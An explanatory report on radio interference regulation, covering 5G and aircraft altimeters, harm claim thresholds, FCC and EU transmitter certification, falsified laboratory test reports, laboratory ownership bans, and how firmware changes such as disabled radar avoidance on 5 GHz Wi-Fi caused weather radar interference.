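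Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told GAO that interference could have either cause, because some stray 5G energy fell inside the altimeter band and altimeters could also pick up the strong signals outside it. T-Mobile argued that an interference study partly funded by the FAA had not shown harm in reasonable scenarios. The FAA replied that a mobile network can accept a 1% chance of a brief outage, but that a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident in low visibility is unacceptable. Measuring transmitters could not have settled their disagreement over how unlikely a scenario has to be before a regulator may ignore it.

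Under a 2022 agreement, wireless companies limited their transmissions, for example by reducing power, while airlines replaced altimeters or fitted filters. About 5,300 aircraft and 11,500 altimeters needed work. The FAA also barred aircraft without suitable equipment from certain landings after June 2023. By the end of September 2023, it considered the near-term risk under control.

The next round of changes began in 2026, when the FCC opened 3.98 to 4.14 GHz to mobile networks, narrowing the gap between mobile and altimeter frequencies to 60 MHz. Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction* gives 27 April 2027 as the start of the auction. This time the government is setting a receiver standard before the new signals arrive. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) proposed the best tolerance that current technology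 could achieve without making altimeters perform worse.

The final rule gives US airliners until 30 December 2030 to upgrade their radio altimeters, and most other affected aircraft until October 2034 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Sets Radio Altimeter Upgrade Deadlines*). Each altimeter replacement in an aeroplane will cost an estimated $80,000 to $120,000. The auction's winners will pay for rebates, which the FCC proposes to set as fixed sums to avoid arguments over individual claims (Ryan, 2026, *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades*).

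The altimeter dispute probably ended sooner than the GPS one because the FAA can ground aircraft that have inadequate receivers. No agency has comparable control over the GPS receivers in phones, tractors and surveying equipment. In the current round, the FCC can also require the buyers of the neighbouring frequencies to help pay for new altimeters.

### Harm claim thresholds

In the early 2010s, Pierre de Vries, of the Silicon Flatirons technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, and colleagues including Dale Hatfield developed a proposal for disputes like these, called harm claim thresholds. A harm claim threshold is the level that an interfering signal, inside or outside a receiver's band, must exceed before the receiver's operator can claim harmful interference. *Interference Limits Policy* (de Vries 2013), a white paper from an FCC advisory council, sets out the proposal.

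The regulator would publish the thresholds in advance. Manufacturers could then decide how to build receivers that tolerate signals up to those levels, or ignore the thresholds and accept the risk, as TV Technology's *FCC Seeks Comments on Improving Receiver Performance* explains. If a dispute arose, investigators would measure the interfering signal, and an operator whose equipment failed below the threshold would have no claim against the transmitter. If the FCC had published such a threshold for the band beside GPS, manufacturers would have known how strong a neighbouring signal to design for, and LightSquared's investors would have known how much power the network could use.

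The proposal is less strict than a receiver standard, which specifies how manufacturers' products must perform. *Harm Claim Thresholds* (de Vries, 2022) describes receivers as "at least" half of the interference problem, and receiver standards as better than nothing but hard to establish. The FCC already uses a related rule at 800 MHz, where users whose receivers don't meet a minimum performance level are not entitled to full protection. NTIA goes further and sets mandatory receiver standards for many federal systems.

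Jon Peha, a former FCC chief technologist, proposed a five-year trial in Communications Daily's *Ex-FCC Chief Technologist Urges Harm-Claim Thresholds in Spectrum Decisions* (2022). Every FCC proposal for a major change to a band would include a harm-claim threshold, so that people could learn how the general principle works in specific cases.

ARRL, which represents radio amateurs, was less enthusiastic. It argued that amateurs did not need receiver standards, because they mainly need protection from other services' unwanted emissions. It later added that the FCC could hardly set thresholds without knowing how much background noise already exists, and complained that a planned study of that noise had been dropped before it began. ARRL (2018) urged the FCC to revive the study. In a 2022 filing summarised by Silicon Flatirons, De Vries replied that most of the critics' worries applied just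 as much to conventional rulemaking. He also suggested that the FCC first use thresholds to negotiate trade-offs, and write them into rules once it had more experience.

That reply is partly fair, since any decision to admit a new service already assumes something about receivers and background noise. It is less convincing for equipment already in use. Altimeters last 30 years or more on average, and nobody can fit a new filter to a satellite in orbit. Better filtering can also delay a signal or make a receiver less sensitive. Safety equipment is an even harder case, because letting manufacturers ignore a threshold would put passengers at risk. For altimeters, the government chose a mandatory standard, which de Vries had told Congress should be a last resort.

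In April 2023 the FCC adopted a policy statement with nine principles covering both transmitters and receivers. TLP's *FCC Releases Policy Statement on Spectrum Management* (2023) notes the FCC's view that a receiver's characteristics can matter as much as a transmitter's. The FCC expects manufacturers and users to plan for busier neighbouring bands, but the statement does not bind them or the FCC. A year later, GAO found that the FCC had not defined goals for the principles, strategies to reach those goals or the barriers to reaching them. GAO recommended that the FCC do so, and the FCC agreed.

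### How far below the limits do real devices stay?

Radio works as well as it does partly because much equipment emits far less than the law allows. *Unwanted emissions of common radio systems* (2016, with new measurements added in 2022), a study by the ECC, a committee of CEPT, compared emissions from samples of equipment with the limits in European standards and international recommendations. The samples included digital television transmitters, mobile base stations, phones, cordless telephones and 2.4 GHz wireless network devices. Except for 4G equipment, the measurements used the same settings as conformance tests.

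In the committee's tests, spurious emissions were typically several tens of decibels below the limits, except at harmonics. A device 30 dB below its limit emits a thousandth of the power it is allowed, so a thousand such devices at equal distance from a receiver together produce as much as one device at the limit. That margin could fully offset the increase in emissions from having many devices. But the committee tested few samples under few conditions, and warned that the samples might not represent later products.

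The study questioned whether the harmonised standards match the state of the art, the yardstick for limiting unwanted emissions in the Radio Equipment Directive's preamble. It did not recommend tightening them, partly because of the possible cost, and called for further study. It raised the idea of setting separate limits for narrow spikes and broad background noise, with a much lower limit for the noise.

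It also asked whether studies of new services should use devices' typical emissions instead of assuming, as they usually do, that equipment only just meets the limits. ICLE, which receives funding from companies on both sides of such disputes, criticises analyses that assume maximum power, minimum distance and the worst conditions all at once. It points to the FCC's decision, upheld by a federal appeals court in 2021, to open the 6 GHz band to unlicensed devices after weighing probabilities. Using typical emissions would let more services share the spectrum, but it would rely on a margin below the limits that manufacturers don't have to maintain and could use up much of by switching to a cheaper filter.

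### What the limits leave to others

Limits on individual transmitters keep most interference local, so millions of people can use Wi-Fi without individual licences. The limits work less well when a very sensitive receiver uses frequencies close to those of a powerful service. In those cases, regulators also leave an empty guard band between the two. The gap makes it easier for filters to block the unwanted signal, but it leaves useful frequencies idle. Better receivers allow a narrower gap, as under the new altimeter rule.

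Enforcement handles the remaining cases. Under section 15.5 of the FCC's rules, the operator of an unlicensed device that causes harmful interference must stop using it if the FCC orders it, even if the device meets every limit. Enforcement must also address owners who alter their equipment, as some did with Wi-Fi devices that interfered with weather radars. But it depends on finding the device responsible. When a thousand lawful devices each add a little noise, switching off any one of them lowers the total by less than a hundredth of a decibel.

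## How is a transmitter tested and certified, and can the laboratories be trusted?

An interfering device is hard to find once someone has plugged it in, so regulators try to stop it before it goes on sale. In the United States, an accredited laboratory must measure a new Wi-Fi router and an authorised certifier must approve the results. In the European Union, the manufacturer can usually test the same router itself and declare that it complies. So even governments with strict emission limits do not all require accredited testing before sale.

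### A router in the laboratory

A manufacturer must first find out which American procedure applies. The FCC's *Approval Guide* describes two, certification and the supplier's declaration of conformity, and some products need both. A router needs certification for its transmitter, which emits radio energy on purpose. The router's processor and memory emit a little as a by-product, and the manufacturer may use the less demanding supplier's declaration for them.

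For certification, the manufacturer chooses one of the roughly 600 laboratories that the FCC recognises and sends it a sample. The sample usually runs special software that keeps it transmitting at full power on one channel, which routers rarely do in homes. In a band as wide as the one at 2.4 GHz, the laboratory must test near the bottom, the middle and the top. For the router this means channels 1, 6 and 11, centred on 2,412, 2,437 and 2,462 MHz.

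To measure power and power density, a technician replaces the router's antenna with a cable that leads to a spectrum analyser, an instrument that displays the power at each frequency. Unwanted emissions can also escape from the case and the wiring, so the technician measures them with the router on a turntable in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. A receiving antenna three metres away moves between 1 and 4 metres above the floor while the turntable rotates. The technician does this with the receiving antenna horizontal and then vertical, and records the highest reading, because a stray emission may be strong in only one direction.

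If the manufacturer wants approval for rod antennas with gains of 2, 3 and 5 dBi and a flat panel with 8 dBi, the laboratory tests only the 5 dBi rod and the panel. The lower-gain rods don't need separate tests because they produce less EIRP from the same transmitter.

The laboratory searches for unwanted emissions starting at the lowest frequency the router generates, or 9 kHz if that is higher. It continues to the tenth harmonic of the highest operating frequency, or 40 GHz if that is lower. For channel 11, the tenth harmonic is at about 24.6 GHz. Suppose the laboratory finds 300 microvolts per metre at the second harmonic, where the limit is 500. The router passes at that frequency by 20 log₁₀(500/300), or about 4.4 dB. The test report lists such results for each channel and antenna, and the person who performed or authorised the tests signs a statement that the data are accurate.

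The manufacturer then applies to a Telecommunication Certification Body (TCB), one of the private certifiers that the FCC authorised in 1998. The application contains the test report, circuit diagrams, photographs and the user manual. The TCB checks whether the evidence shows compliance, normally without measuring the router again. If it is satisfied, it uploads the file to the FCC's database and issues the grant of certification there.

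The router's label carries an FCC ID, which combines a code the FCC assigns to the company with one the company chooses for the product. Anyone can type the ID into the database and read the test report, except for any parts the FCC has agreed to keep confidential. The manufacturer remains responsible for making later units match the sample, and some design changes require further approval.

### What accreditation covers

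The FCC relies on two international standards to decide whom to trust. One of them, ISO/IEC 17025, requires laboratories to be competent and impartial. In practice, they must have staff who know the test methods, be able to trace their instruments' calibration to national measurement standards, keep records good enough for someone else to repeat a test, and estimate the uncertainty of their measurements.

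Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers, the people who evaluate a product may not also make the final decision to certify it, and a certifier may not design or sell the products it certifies. Under the FCC's own rules, a telecommunication certification body (TCB) also may not hire another company to carry out its reviews or make its certification decisions.

An accreditation body sends assessors to check that a laboratory meets ISO/IEC 17025. According to the FCC, four organisations accredit laboratories in the United States, and three of them also accredit laboratories in countries such as China that have no mutual recognition agreement with the United States. Under such an agreement, two governments accept each other's test results and sometimes certificates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, is responsible for accrediting American TCBs. The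 FCC makes the final decision on whether to recognise a laboratory or TCB, and each must be reassessed at least every two years.

These assessments establish that a laboratory can measure a transmitter correctly. They are weaker evidence that it did so on a particular day, because assessors see only a small part of its work. Accreditation bodies also do not consider national security.

### When nobody has agreed how to test

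Accreditation is of limited use when a product is so new that engineers have not settled on a test method. The FCC keeps a list of such technologies, and a TCB must consult the FCC before approving a product on the list, a process called pre-approval guidance. The TCB first examines the application and identifies the questions it can't answer alone. FCC engineers then give guidance and may ask for more measurements or a sample of the product. The TCB follows this guidance to finish its review, then sends the FCC the complete application with a request to grant it.

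The FCC's April 2026 order on laboratories and certifiers reports that 1,202 items were processed this way in 2025. Its cost estimate uses about 3,369 applications, so the two figures presumably count different things. The order gives the delay as "several months" in one passage and typically two to six weeks in another. It instructs FCC staff to publish statistics on processing times.

The order also created a faster queue for products tested in the United States or in a country with a reciprocal agreement, and those products need the extra review for a shorter list of technologies. The FCC argues that it can trust these laboratories with confidential designs and can compel them to answer questions promptly. That may be true, but the review was originally required because some test methods were immature, and the location of the laboratory does not change that.

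Nearly any test of a frontier AI system would belong on a list like this today. The FCC's procedure lets a regulator start certifying products before every test method is ready, but only if the regulator employs engineers who can judge the difficult cases themselves.

### Declaring compliance without an accredited laboratory

The supplier's declaration covers many products that emit radio energy only as a by-product, such as computer monitors. Their makers must test them but can use any laboratory, including their own, as long as they keep records of the facility and the measurements. Without a TCB reviewing the results, the maker or importer then guarantees that every unit complies and supplies a compliance statement with the product.

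In 2025 the FCC asked whether to require accredited laboratories for these products too. In April 2026 it decided not to, at least for now. An FCC document in July 2026 covered the registration of such products, among other topics. The public currently has no central list of them, which makes it harder to trace a product that causes trouble.

European law allows self-declaration for transmitters as well. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, a manufacturer that fully applies the harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal may assess its own product. For the router's 2.4 GHz radio, the standard is EN 300 328. The manufacturer can measure the router itself or hire a laboratory, which does not have to be accredited. The manufacturer then assembles the technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the router. It must keep the documentation for ten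 years and show it to national authorities on request, but it does not have to publish its test results.

A manufacturer must involve a notified body if it applies the radio standards only in part, or if no harmonised standard exists for its product. Notified bodies are organisations that a national government has judged competent and reported to the European Commission. The notified body reviews the technical documentation for the design and, if satisfied, issues a type-examination certificate. It does not have to examine a specimen, so even this route does not guarantee that an independent engineer has measured the transmitter. Alternatively, the manufacturer can have a notified body approve and audit its whole quality system.

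A restriction on a cited standard can also make a notified body necessary. In January 2025, the Commission cited cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment but withheld the presumption of conformity from products that let their owners go without a password. A company selling such a router needed a notified body to assess its password protection, even if the company could assess the router's emissions itself.

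For most radio equipment, the CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, though shoppers may take it for an official certificate. Self-declaration keeps costs low and gets products to market quickly, but the first outsider to look at the test results may be an inspector investigating a complaint.

### Checks after approval

American TCBs must test samples of the product types they have certified, which is called post-market surveillance. The FCC's guidance has generally set the rate at 5%, but TCBs have been unsure how to apply it. If the 5% refers to certificates issued in the same calendar year, a TCB can't know its quota until the year ends. In its April 2026 order, the FCC told its staff to settle this question and to revise the surveillance procedures, which dated from April 2022.

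A 5% sample will often miss a problem that affects only a few products. Suppose a TCB certifies 1,000 products in a year and 20 of them exceed a limit. If it chooses 50 at random, it has about a 36% chance of picking none of the 20. The real chance may be higher, because TCBs are allowed to request samples directly from the manufacturer, and a manufacturer whose product exceeds the limit can send a unit prepared to pass. Some manufacturers do not cooperate at all, and the FCC has asked its staff to give TCBs a way to report them.

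The TCB is also checking its own earlier decisions, so a failure may reflect badly on its review. SGS North America, part of a large Swiss testing group, suggested that the FCC choose the products to audit, write to the manufacturers itself and make the final decision in each case. The FCC agreed to be more active and told its staff to publish significant failures. Until the FCC publishes more, outsiders can't easily tell what proportion of certified products break the rules.

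European authorities rely more on checks of products already on the market. Inspectors take products from shops and importers, arrange tests, and can order a manufacturer to correct or recall a product. They tend to choose cheap or suspicious products, so the failure rates they find don't represent the whole market. Some failures are for a missing address or declaration, which may make a manufacturer hard to trace but does not cause interference.

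### Copied test reports

The clearest recent failure of American certification involved SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China. An American organisation had accredited it, and the FCC had recognised it since October 2021. In March 2026, FCC staff asked the laboratory to explain why several of its reports contained the same test data for different products. According to the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), SLG-CPC did not dispute the finding and identified 21 more FCC IDs with the same problem.

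That brought the total to 33 incorrect or falsified reports. They cover 30 products, because three appear twice in the FCC's list. SLG-CPC had tested for roughly 300 applications, so this affected about a tenth of its work. The FCC describes some of the products that shared data as "wholly different". Its order includes no new measurements of them, so it does not show whether they exceed the limits.

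The FCC's findings are tentative. On 9 June 2026 the FCC gave SLG-CPC 35 days to explain why it should keep its recognition, and the outcome is unclear. A month later, the FCC announced action against a second laboratory concerning 40 FCC IDs. One group of those IDs includes a 4G smartphone and a Bluetooth tool for diagnosing faults in cars, two products whose emissions should look quite different.

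SLG-CPC blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures" by its staff. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026), a news release, treats the laboratory's reply as a confession that it had falsified reports. The order, however, tentatively finds that the laboratory acted wilfully, which in law includes careless disregard of the rules as well as deliberate deceit, so the FCC did not have to decide between fraud and incompetence.

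Poor review would explain why nobody caught the copied data, but not how it got into the reports. An engineer who reuses an old report as a template might forget to replace the numbers, which is believable for one or two reports but much less so for 33. The cause matters because better training and review could fix careless work, but a laboratory that invents results will probably also invent its training and review records.

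Several safeguards failed before the FCC noticed. A TCB had approved every application, and under the two-year rule the laboratory's accreditor should have reassessed it at least twice. Each report may have looked normal on its own, and the copying showed only when someone compared reports for different products. Surveillance might also have missed it. If each of the 30 products had a 5% chance of being chosen for testing, the chance that TCBs would have chosen none of them was 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Any product they did choose would have passed if its emissions were within the limits.

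Software could easily compare every new report with all the earlier ones, since the files are already in one database. The FCC has asked for advice on modernising that database, after a commenter argued that investigators need better tools to find evasion. American certification has an advantage here because its test data are public. In Europe, manufacturers keep the reports themselves, so authorities would find it much harder to spot the same trick.

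### Who owns the laboratory, and where it is

Most laboratories the FCC has removed since 2025 lost recognition because of who owned or controlled them. In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories, certifiers and accreditation bodies controlled by "prohibited entities", which include foreign adversary governments and companies on several federal lists. A laboratory is disqualified if a prohibited entity owns 10% of it, and it must report any owner with a share of 5% or more.

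When the rules took effect that September, the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. Twenty-three laboratories had lost recognition or failed to obtain or renew it by April 2026. Some were joint ventures with well-known Western testing companies.

The FCC applies the threshold strictly. On 13 November 2026, it withdrew recognition from the Shenzhen branch of SGS-CSTC (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*). A subsidiary of the Swiss company SGS owns 85% of the venture, and a Chinese state-owned company owns 15%. The laboratory objected that the state-owned company did not control it, since the SGS subsidiary appointed seven of the ten directors and chose the general manager. The FCC replied that 15% was over the limit. It based its decision on the laboratory's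 ownership, not on any error in its measurements.

A fixed ownership threshold is easy to apply and hard to evade with assurances about who controls a laboratory. It will also exclude some laboratories that measure accurately, and it does not stop a privately owned laboratory from submitting copied data. The FCC's case against SLG-CPC rests on false reports, and nothing in the order suggests the laboratory broke the ownership rules.

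The FCC has since turned from who owns the laboratories to where they are located. On 29 October 2026 it voted unanimously to stop recognising laboratories in countries, including China, that do not accept American ones on equal terms. The ban takes effect in December 2028. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, reports that Chinese laboratories tested more than 82% of the new devices approved for sale in the United States in 2025. American laboratories tested about 4%, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

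Laboratories outside China therefore did less than 18% of the testing in 2025. If the number of new devices stays the same, they will need to do more than five times as much within about two years. Technology and telecommunications trade groups warned before the vote that a ban would needlessly reduce the world's testing capacity, Broadband Breakfast reported. Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language* reports that a trade group for American laboratories asked the FCC to word a planned restriction more narrowly, even though those laboratories might expect to gain business from it.

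Until the middle of the last decade, the FCC recognised laboratories only in the United States and in countries with mutual recognition agreements. The agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, argues in an FCC statement that dropping this condition caused most testing to move to countries that refuse such agreements. The rule change probably contributed to the move, but so many electronics are made in China that many companies would have wanted to test there anyway.

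Carr argues that laboratories handle confidential products months before release, and that a hostile government could use them to steal designs or get insecure equipment approved. The US Justice Department also warned the FCC about the theft of business secrets. These risks are plausible, but the FCC has published little evidence that test laboratories have leaked designs. Its April 2026 order cites how quickly Chinese phone makers imitated the iPhone X after its launch, including its wallpaper and marketing videos, but anyone could have copied those from a phone bought in a shop.

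The FCC has a stronger argument about enforcement. It has proposed the maximum penalty against a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras for false statements in an application, but it complains that some foreign companies use the treaty on serving legal documents abroad to avoid accountability. An American laboratory can't easily ignore an FCC inquiry, which is a good reason to care where a laboratory is, whether or not its government is hostile.

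China objects on both legal and cost grounds. Its State Administration for Market Regulation told the FCC that a related proposal, which would make laboratories disclose where their employees work, violated the non-discrimination principle of a World Trade Organization agreement. The FCC answered that those provisions do not apply to accrediting laboratories. After the October vote, *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026) quoted Chinese analysts who predicted higher costs and disrupted supply chains. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but American trade groups share the concern about capacity.

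None of this shows that Chinese laboratories measure less accurately than others. With 82% of the testing in China, most of the bad reports would come from there even if laboratories everywhere were equally careless. A fair comparison would need each country's error rate, which the FCC's orders do not include. The ban may reduce the risk of espionage and make laboratories easier to punish, but its effect on the accuracy of test reports is unknown.

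### The manufacturer pays the tester

Laboratories face a conflict of interest wherever they are, because the manufacturer chooses and pays both the laboratory and the TCB. A failed test delays the product, and the annoyed manufacturer may take its next one to another laboratory. Certification carries the same legal weight whether the laboratory was strict or lenient, so a manufacturer that only wants the FCC ID has no reason to choose a strict one.

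Laboratories also have a reason to be honest, since they would lose all their certification work if they lost recognition. The strength of this deterrent depends on how much a laboratory has to lose and how likely the FCC is to catch it. Suppose skipping the tests for one report saves $2,000, and losing recognition would cost a large laboratory $2 million. Cheating would then lose money on average if the chance of detection were above one in 1,000. For a small laboratory that would lose only $50,000, the chance would have to be above one in 25. The threat of withdrawal should therefore work better on large testing companies than on small ones that can close and reopen under another name.

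Limits and certificates exist largely to restrain manufacturers that care less about interference, and those manufacturers are the most likely to look for a lenient laboratory. Careful manufacturers have reason to want an accurate test, because a recall can cost far more than a redesign, and most engineers presumably want to do honest work.

ISO/IEC 17025 and 17065 both require impartiality, and accreditors check for it, but manufacturers can still choose who tests their products. A laboratory and a TCB may also have the same owner, so that one part of a company reviews another part's measurements. In 2025 the FCC asked whether to forbid such reviews. In April 2026 it declined to do so but left the question open.

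It did accept a Justice Department proposal for a confidential channel through which people in the industry can report suspected violations. The department had pointed out that commercial relationships may discourage them from speaking up. An engineer who sees a rival's suspicious report may work for a company that has the same clients.

Other remedies would change who chooses the tester or who pays. A regulator could assign laboratories at random and pay them from a common fund that manufacturers contribute to at a fixed rate. A laboratory would then gain nothing by pleasing a particular client. This would be slower and less flexible than the present market, and manufacturers would have to send unreleased products to laboratories they had not chosen.

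A cheaper option is to leave the first test as it is and make the later checks independent. The FCC has asked whether to charge an extra fee, perhaps $20,000, for each application that relies on a laboratory in a country without a reciprocal agreement, and spend the money on surveillance and audits. It could use such funds to buy products from shops and have a laboratory with no ties to the manufacturer retest them.

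## What happens when software can change a certified transmitter?

When a laboratory retests a router bought from a shop, it measures what the router emits with the software installed at the time. The manufacturer may later update that software, and owners of some routers could once raise the power by changing a setting. FCC certification therefore covers a particular transmitter with particular antennas, accessories and operating limits, and FCC rules specify which parts of this configuration may change and who may change them.

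### What the approval covers

An owner may replace a router's antenna with another of the same type and equal or lower gain, but any other antenna needs further approval. A manufacturer that certifies a transmitter, an amplifier and an antenna as one system must sell them together, and customers must use them together. According to the eCFR, in a few bands, including 2.4 GHz, a company may sell an amplifier separately, but only if a special connector or electronic check stops it from working outside the approved system. Devices that need professional installation may have ordinary antenna sockets, and the installer is responsible for fitting the right antenna.

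Many laptop makers avoid certifying a radio themselves by buying a certified module, a self-contained transmitter that fits inside another product. Section 15.212 generally requires the module to have its own shielding and power regulation. It must also buffer the data it receives, so that a laptop sending data too fast can't push the module's emissions over the limit. The laboratory tests the module outside of any other product. The laptop maker can then change almost everything else in the computer without affecting the module's approval.

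Section 15.202 is more permissive about phones and other client devices, which transmit only under the control of a master device such as a router. It allows a phone sold in the United States to be capable of using frequencies that American law forbids, provided the phone uses only permitted ones under the master's control. The master must be limited to permitted frequencies, and so must a phone that can act as a master, such as by creating a hotspot. The allowance for client devices lets manufacturers sell the same phone in many countries, but the phone's compliance then depends on software.

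### Which changes need approval

The eCFR's *§ 2.1043 Changes in certificated equipment* sorts changes by their effect on emissions.

| Change | What the certificate holder must do |
|---|---|
| Software that does not affect radio emissions | Nothing, and other people may make the change too |
| Class I: does not worsen the characteristics reported to the FCC | Nothing |
| Class II: worsens them, but the device still meets the rules | File new test results and wait for acceptance before selling the changed device |
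| Class III: new software takes a software-defined radio beyond its approved frequencies, modulation or power, or changes the circumstances in which it transmits | File new test results and wait for acceptance before loading the software |
| Other changes to maximum power or to the circuits that set the frequency | Apply for a new certification |

Suppose the manufacturer of the router tested earlier switches to a cheaper filter, and the second harmonic rises from 300 to 400 microvolts per metre. The limit is 500, so this is a Class II change. The manufacturer needs new measurements of the affected emissions but doesn't have to repeat the whole certification.

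Class III exists because of software-defined radios, in which software sets the frequency, modulation or power. Before the FCC's *Software Defined Radios* (2001), a manufacturer that changed any of these had to get a new approval, even if the hardware stayed the same. The FCC's *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2005) addressed which radios had to follow the software-defined rules and resist unauthorised modification. A manufacturer can use Class III only if it has made no Class II changes to the original device, which presumably ensures that the new software runs on hardware whose emissions the FCC already knows.

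Licensed radio amateurs may modify certified amateur equipment for their own stations without following these classes, but they are still responsible for meeting the technical standards.

One weakness of the system is that a manufacturer must know what a change does before it can tell whether the change needs testing. If an update alters emissions by accident, the manufacturer will probably treat it as needing no filing, and nobody will measure the result. Developers who update AI models after testing face a similar problem.

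### Wi-Fi and weather radar

Software changes had serious consequences in the 5 GHz band. Airports use weather radars at 5,600 to 5,650 MHz to detect wind shear, a sudden change in wind that endangers aircraft near the ground. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010) quotes FAA figures showing that wind shear contributed to at least 32 accidents and incidents between 1964 and 1986, in which over 600 people died.

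In 2003 the FCC opened these frequencies to unlicensed devices that could detect and avoid radars, a technique called dynamic frequency selection. An access point, such as a router, must listen for 60 seconds before it uses a channel, then keep listening between packets of data. If it receives a radar signal stronger than about half a nanowatt, the whole network must leave the channel within 10 seconds and stay away for 30 minutes.

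The FCC certified the first of these devices in August 2006, and by early 2009 the FAA had found interference on several weather radars. That March, NTIA engineers investigated a radar in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which had interference from ten directions. Unlicensed 5 GHz equipment on tall buildings and towers caused the interference from nine of them. The radar's signal at these sites was at least 10,000 times stronger than the detection threshold, so the devices should have received it easily.

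The engineers placed one model on a rooftop and tuned it to the radar's frequency. It listened for 60 seconds, missed the radar and began transmitting. It took three minutes to detect the radar in one trial and five in another. With its antenna facing away, it transmitted for 15 minutes without detecting anything, until the engineers turned it off.

Indoors, another unit of the same model always immediately detected the simulated radar signal used in FCC certification tests. The simulated pulses were as long as the real ones, but the real pulses came two to three times as often. That difference may explain the failure, although the engineers could not confirm that both units ran the same firmware (the software built into a device). A second manufacturer's device detected neither signal. Its case had no FCC ID, and users could turn off its radar avoidance.

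The US government would not disclose the exact signals of some radars, and it wanted devices to recognise radars in general, including future ones. It therefore chose test signals that covered a range of pulse lengths and rates, but the range was too narrow at first. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed National* (Sanders, Drocella and colleagues, 2019) attributes most of the interference either to this lack of radar data or to unauthorised changes by the devices' operators.

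Many of those people were small internet providers using 5 GHz links to reach customers. Their equipment had a menu for choosing the country of operation, and word spread that choosing a country such as Brazil instead of the United States switched off radar avoidance. The link then started without the 60-second wait and never had to change channel. Some providers also fitted larger antennas than the FCC had approved. NTIA also found uncertified devices and devices modified to operate outside their authorised band. It did not find indoor devices causing interference.

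Even an honest operator could end up with a device that failed to detect radars. Manufacturers updated their firmware often, and the FCC neither tracked the versions nor generally required new radar tests. Sanders and colleagues report that NTIA and the FCC documented updates that accidentally impaired radar detection. The engineers who wrote the updates usually had no equipment to check for this. NTIA's test system had taken about two years of engineering work and cost roughly $650,000 in 2019 dollars. NTIA could afford to test only a handful of shop-bought devices a year, so the first sign of a faulty update might be interference with a radar.

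The FCC suspended new certifications for this kind of equipment for nearly three years. It later required manufacturers to lock the country setting, and, according to slides from the FCC (2014), devices had to listen across 100% of their signal's bandwidth instead of 80%. The San Juan tests support that change, because the model on the rooftop sometimes missed the radar when tuned only 10 MHz away from it. FCC laboratory guidance, in a copy hosted by a manufacturer, also describes a voluntary database where operators can register outdoor devices within 35 km of a weather radar, so that investigators can quickly find nearby equipment if interference appears.

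The FCC took 53 enforcement actions between 2007 and September 2019, though some companies account for several of them. In Puerto Rico, its agents traced interference to an AT&T transmitter operating at 5,605 MHz. The model was certified only for 5,735 to 5,840 MHz, according to the FCC notice quoted by Marcus Spectrum Solutions. In Utah, an internet provider's staff acknowledged that radar avoidance was off on two transmitters, according to TV Technology's *FCC Cites Utah Broadband for FAA Radar Interference*. The FCC later proposed fining three companies $25,000 each for disabling the same function, the test laboratory Rhein Tech Laboratories reports.

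These offenders were easier to find than most sources of interference, because the radar's display showed the direction of each one and the equipment stood on rooftops. Some operators broke the rules again after the FCC fined them. Sanders and colleagues conclude that radar avoidance will need permanent government testing and enforcement. They also think manufacturers should have introduced the devices at a few sites near radars first, so the government could correct the certification tests before wider sales.

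### The router firmware dispute

In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers to secure the software of all devices in these 5 GHz bands against unauthorised changes to their country setting, frequencies, modulation or maximum power. Davis Wright Tremaine (2014), a law firm, explained that manufacturers could choose the method but had to describe it when they applied for certification. The FCC declined to require that devices stop working after an unauthorised change.

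The dispute began in March 2015, when FCC application guidance asked applicants to explain how they protected a device from "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". DD-WRT is replacement software that many people install on their routers. It can alter the radio settings, but people also use it to fix security flaws or add features after a manufacturer stops issuing updates. Its users read the question as an instruction to block it.

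The FCC was concerned only with the radio, but the easiest way for manufacturers to protect it was to lock the entire router, according to Hackaday's *FCC Reaches Agreement With Router Manufacturers* (2016), and a few large ones did so. When the FCC proposed extending the security requirement to more kinds of devices, it received thousands of comments, many asking whether it wanted to ban all third-party software. Julius Knapp, its head of engineering, replied that the FCC did not intend to encourage manufacturers to prevent all modifications. The FCC clarified its position that November, but TP-Link, a large router manufacturer, was already preparing to lock its products.

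TP-Link had sold routers in the United States that let users change the country setting and exceed the approved power on certain channels. CommLawBlog, a blog by communications lawyers, describes these as 5 GHz units, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* place the violation at 2.4 GHz. EFF and Techdirt are probably right, because American routers often have to lower their power on the highest 2.4 GHz channels.

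The FCC announced a settlement with TP-Link on 1 August 2016. The company agreed to pay $200,000, stop selling the non-compliant routers and set up a compliance programme, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. It also agreed to work with open-source developers and chip manufacturers so that customers could install third-party firmware. Travis LeBlanc, the FCC's head of enforcement, said in PCR's *TP-Link fined $200,000 for breaking WiFi rules* (2016) that manufacturers must protect the radio's settings but users are "otherwise free to customize their routers".

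CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) pointed out that no FCC rule required a router to accept third-party software. CommLawBlog could not recall another settlement in which the FCC had imposed a term based on a general policy rather than a specific rule. EFF welcomed the settlement, partly because independent developers often fix security flaws that manufacturers neglect. But it objected that manufacturers would probably keep the radio's own firmware closed, so owners could never control the whole device. A week later, TP-Link said outside developers would first have to show that their software gave no access to the frequency or power settings.

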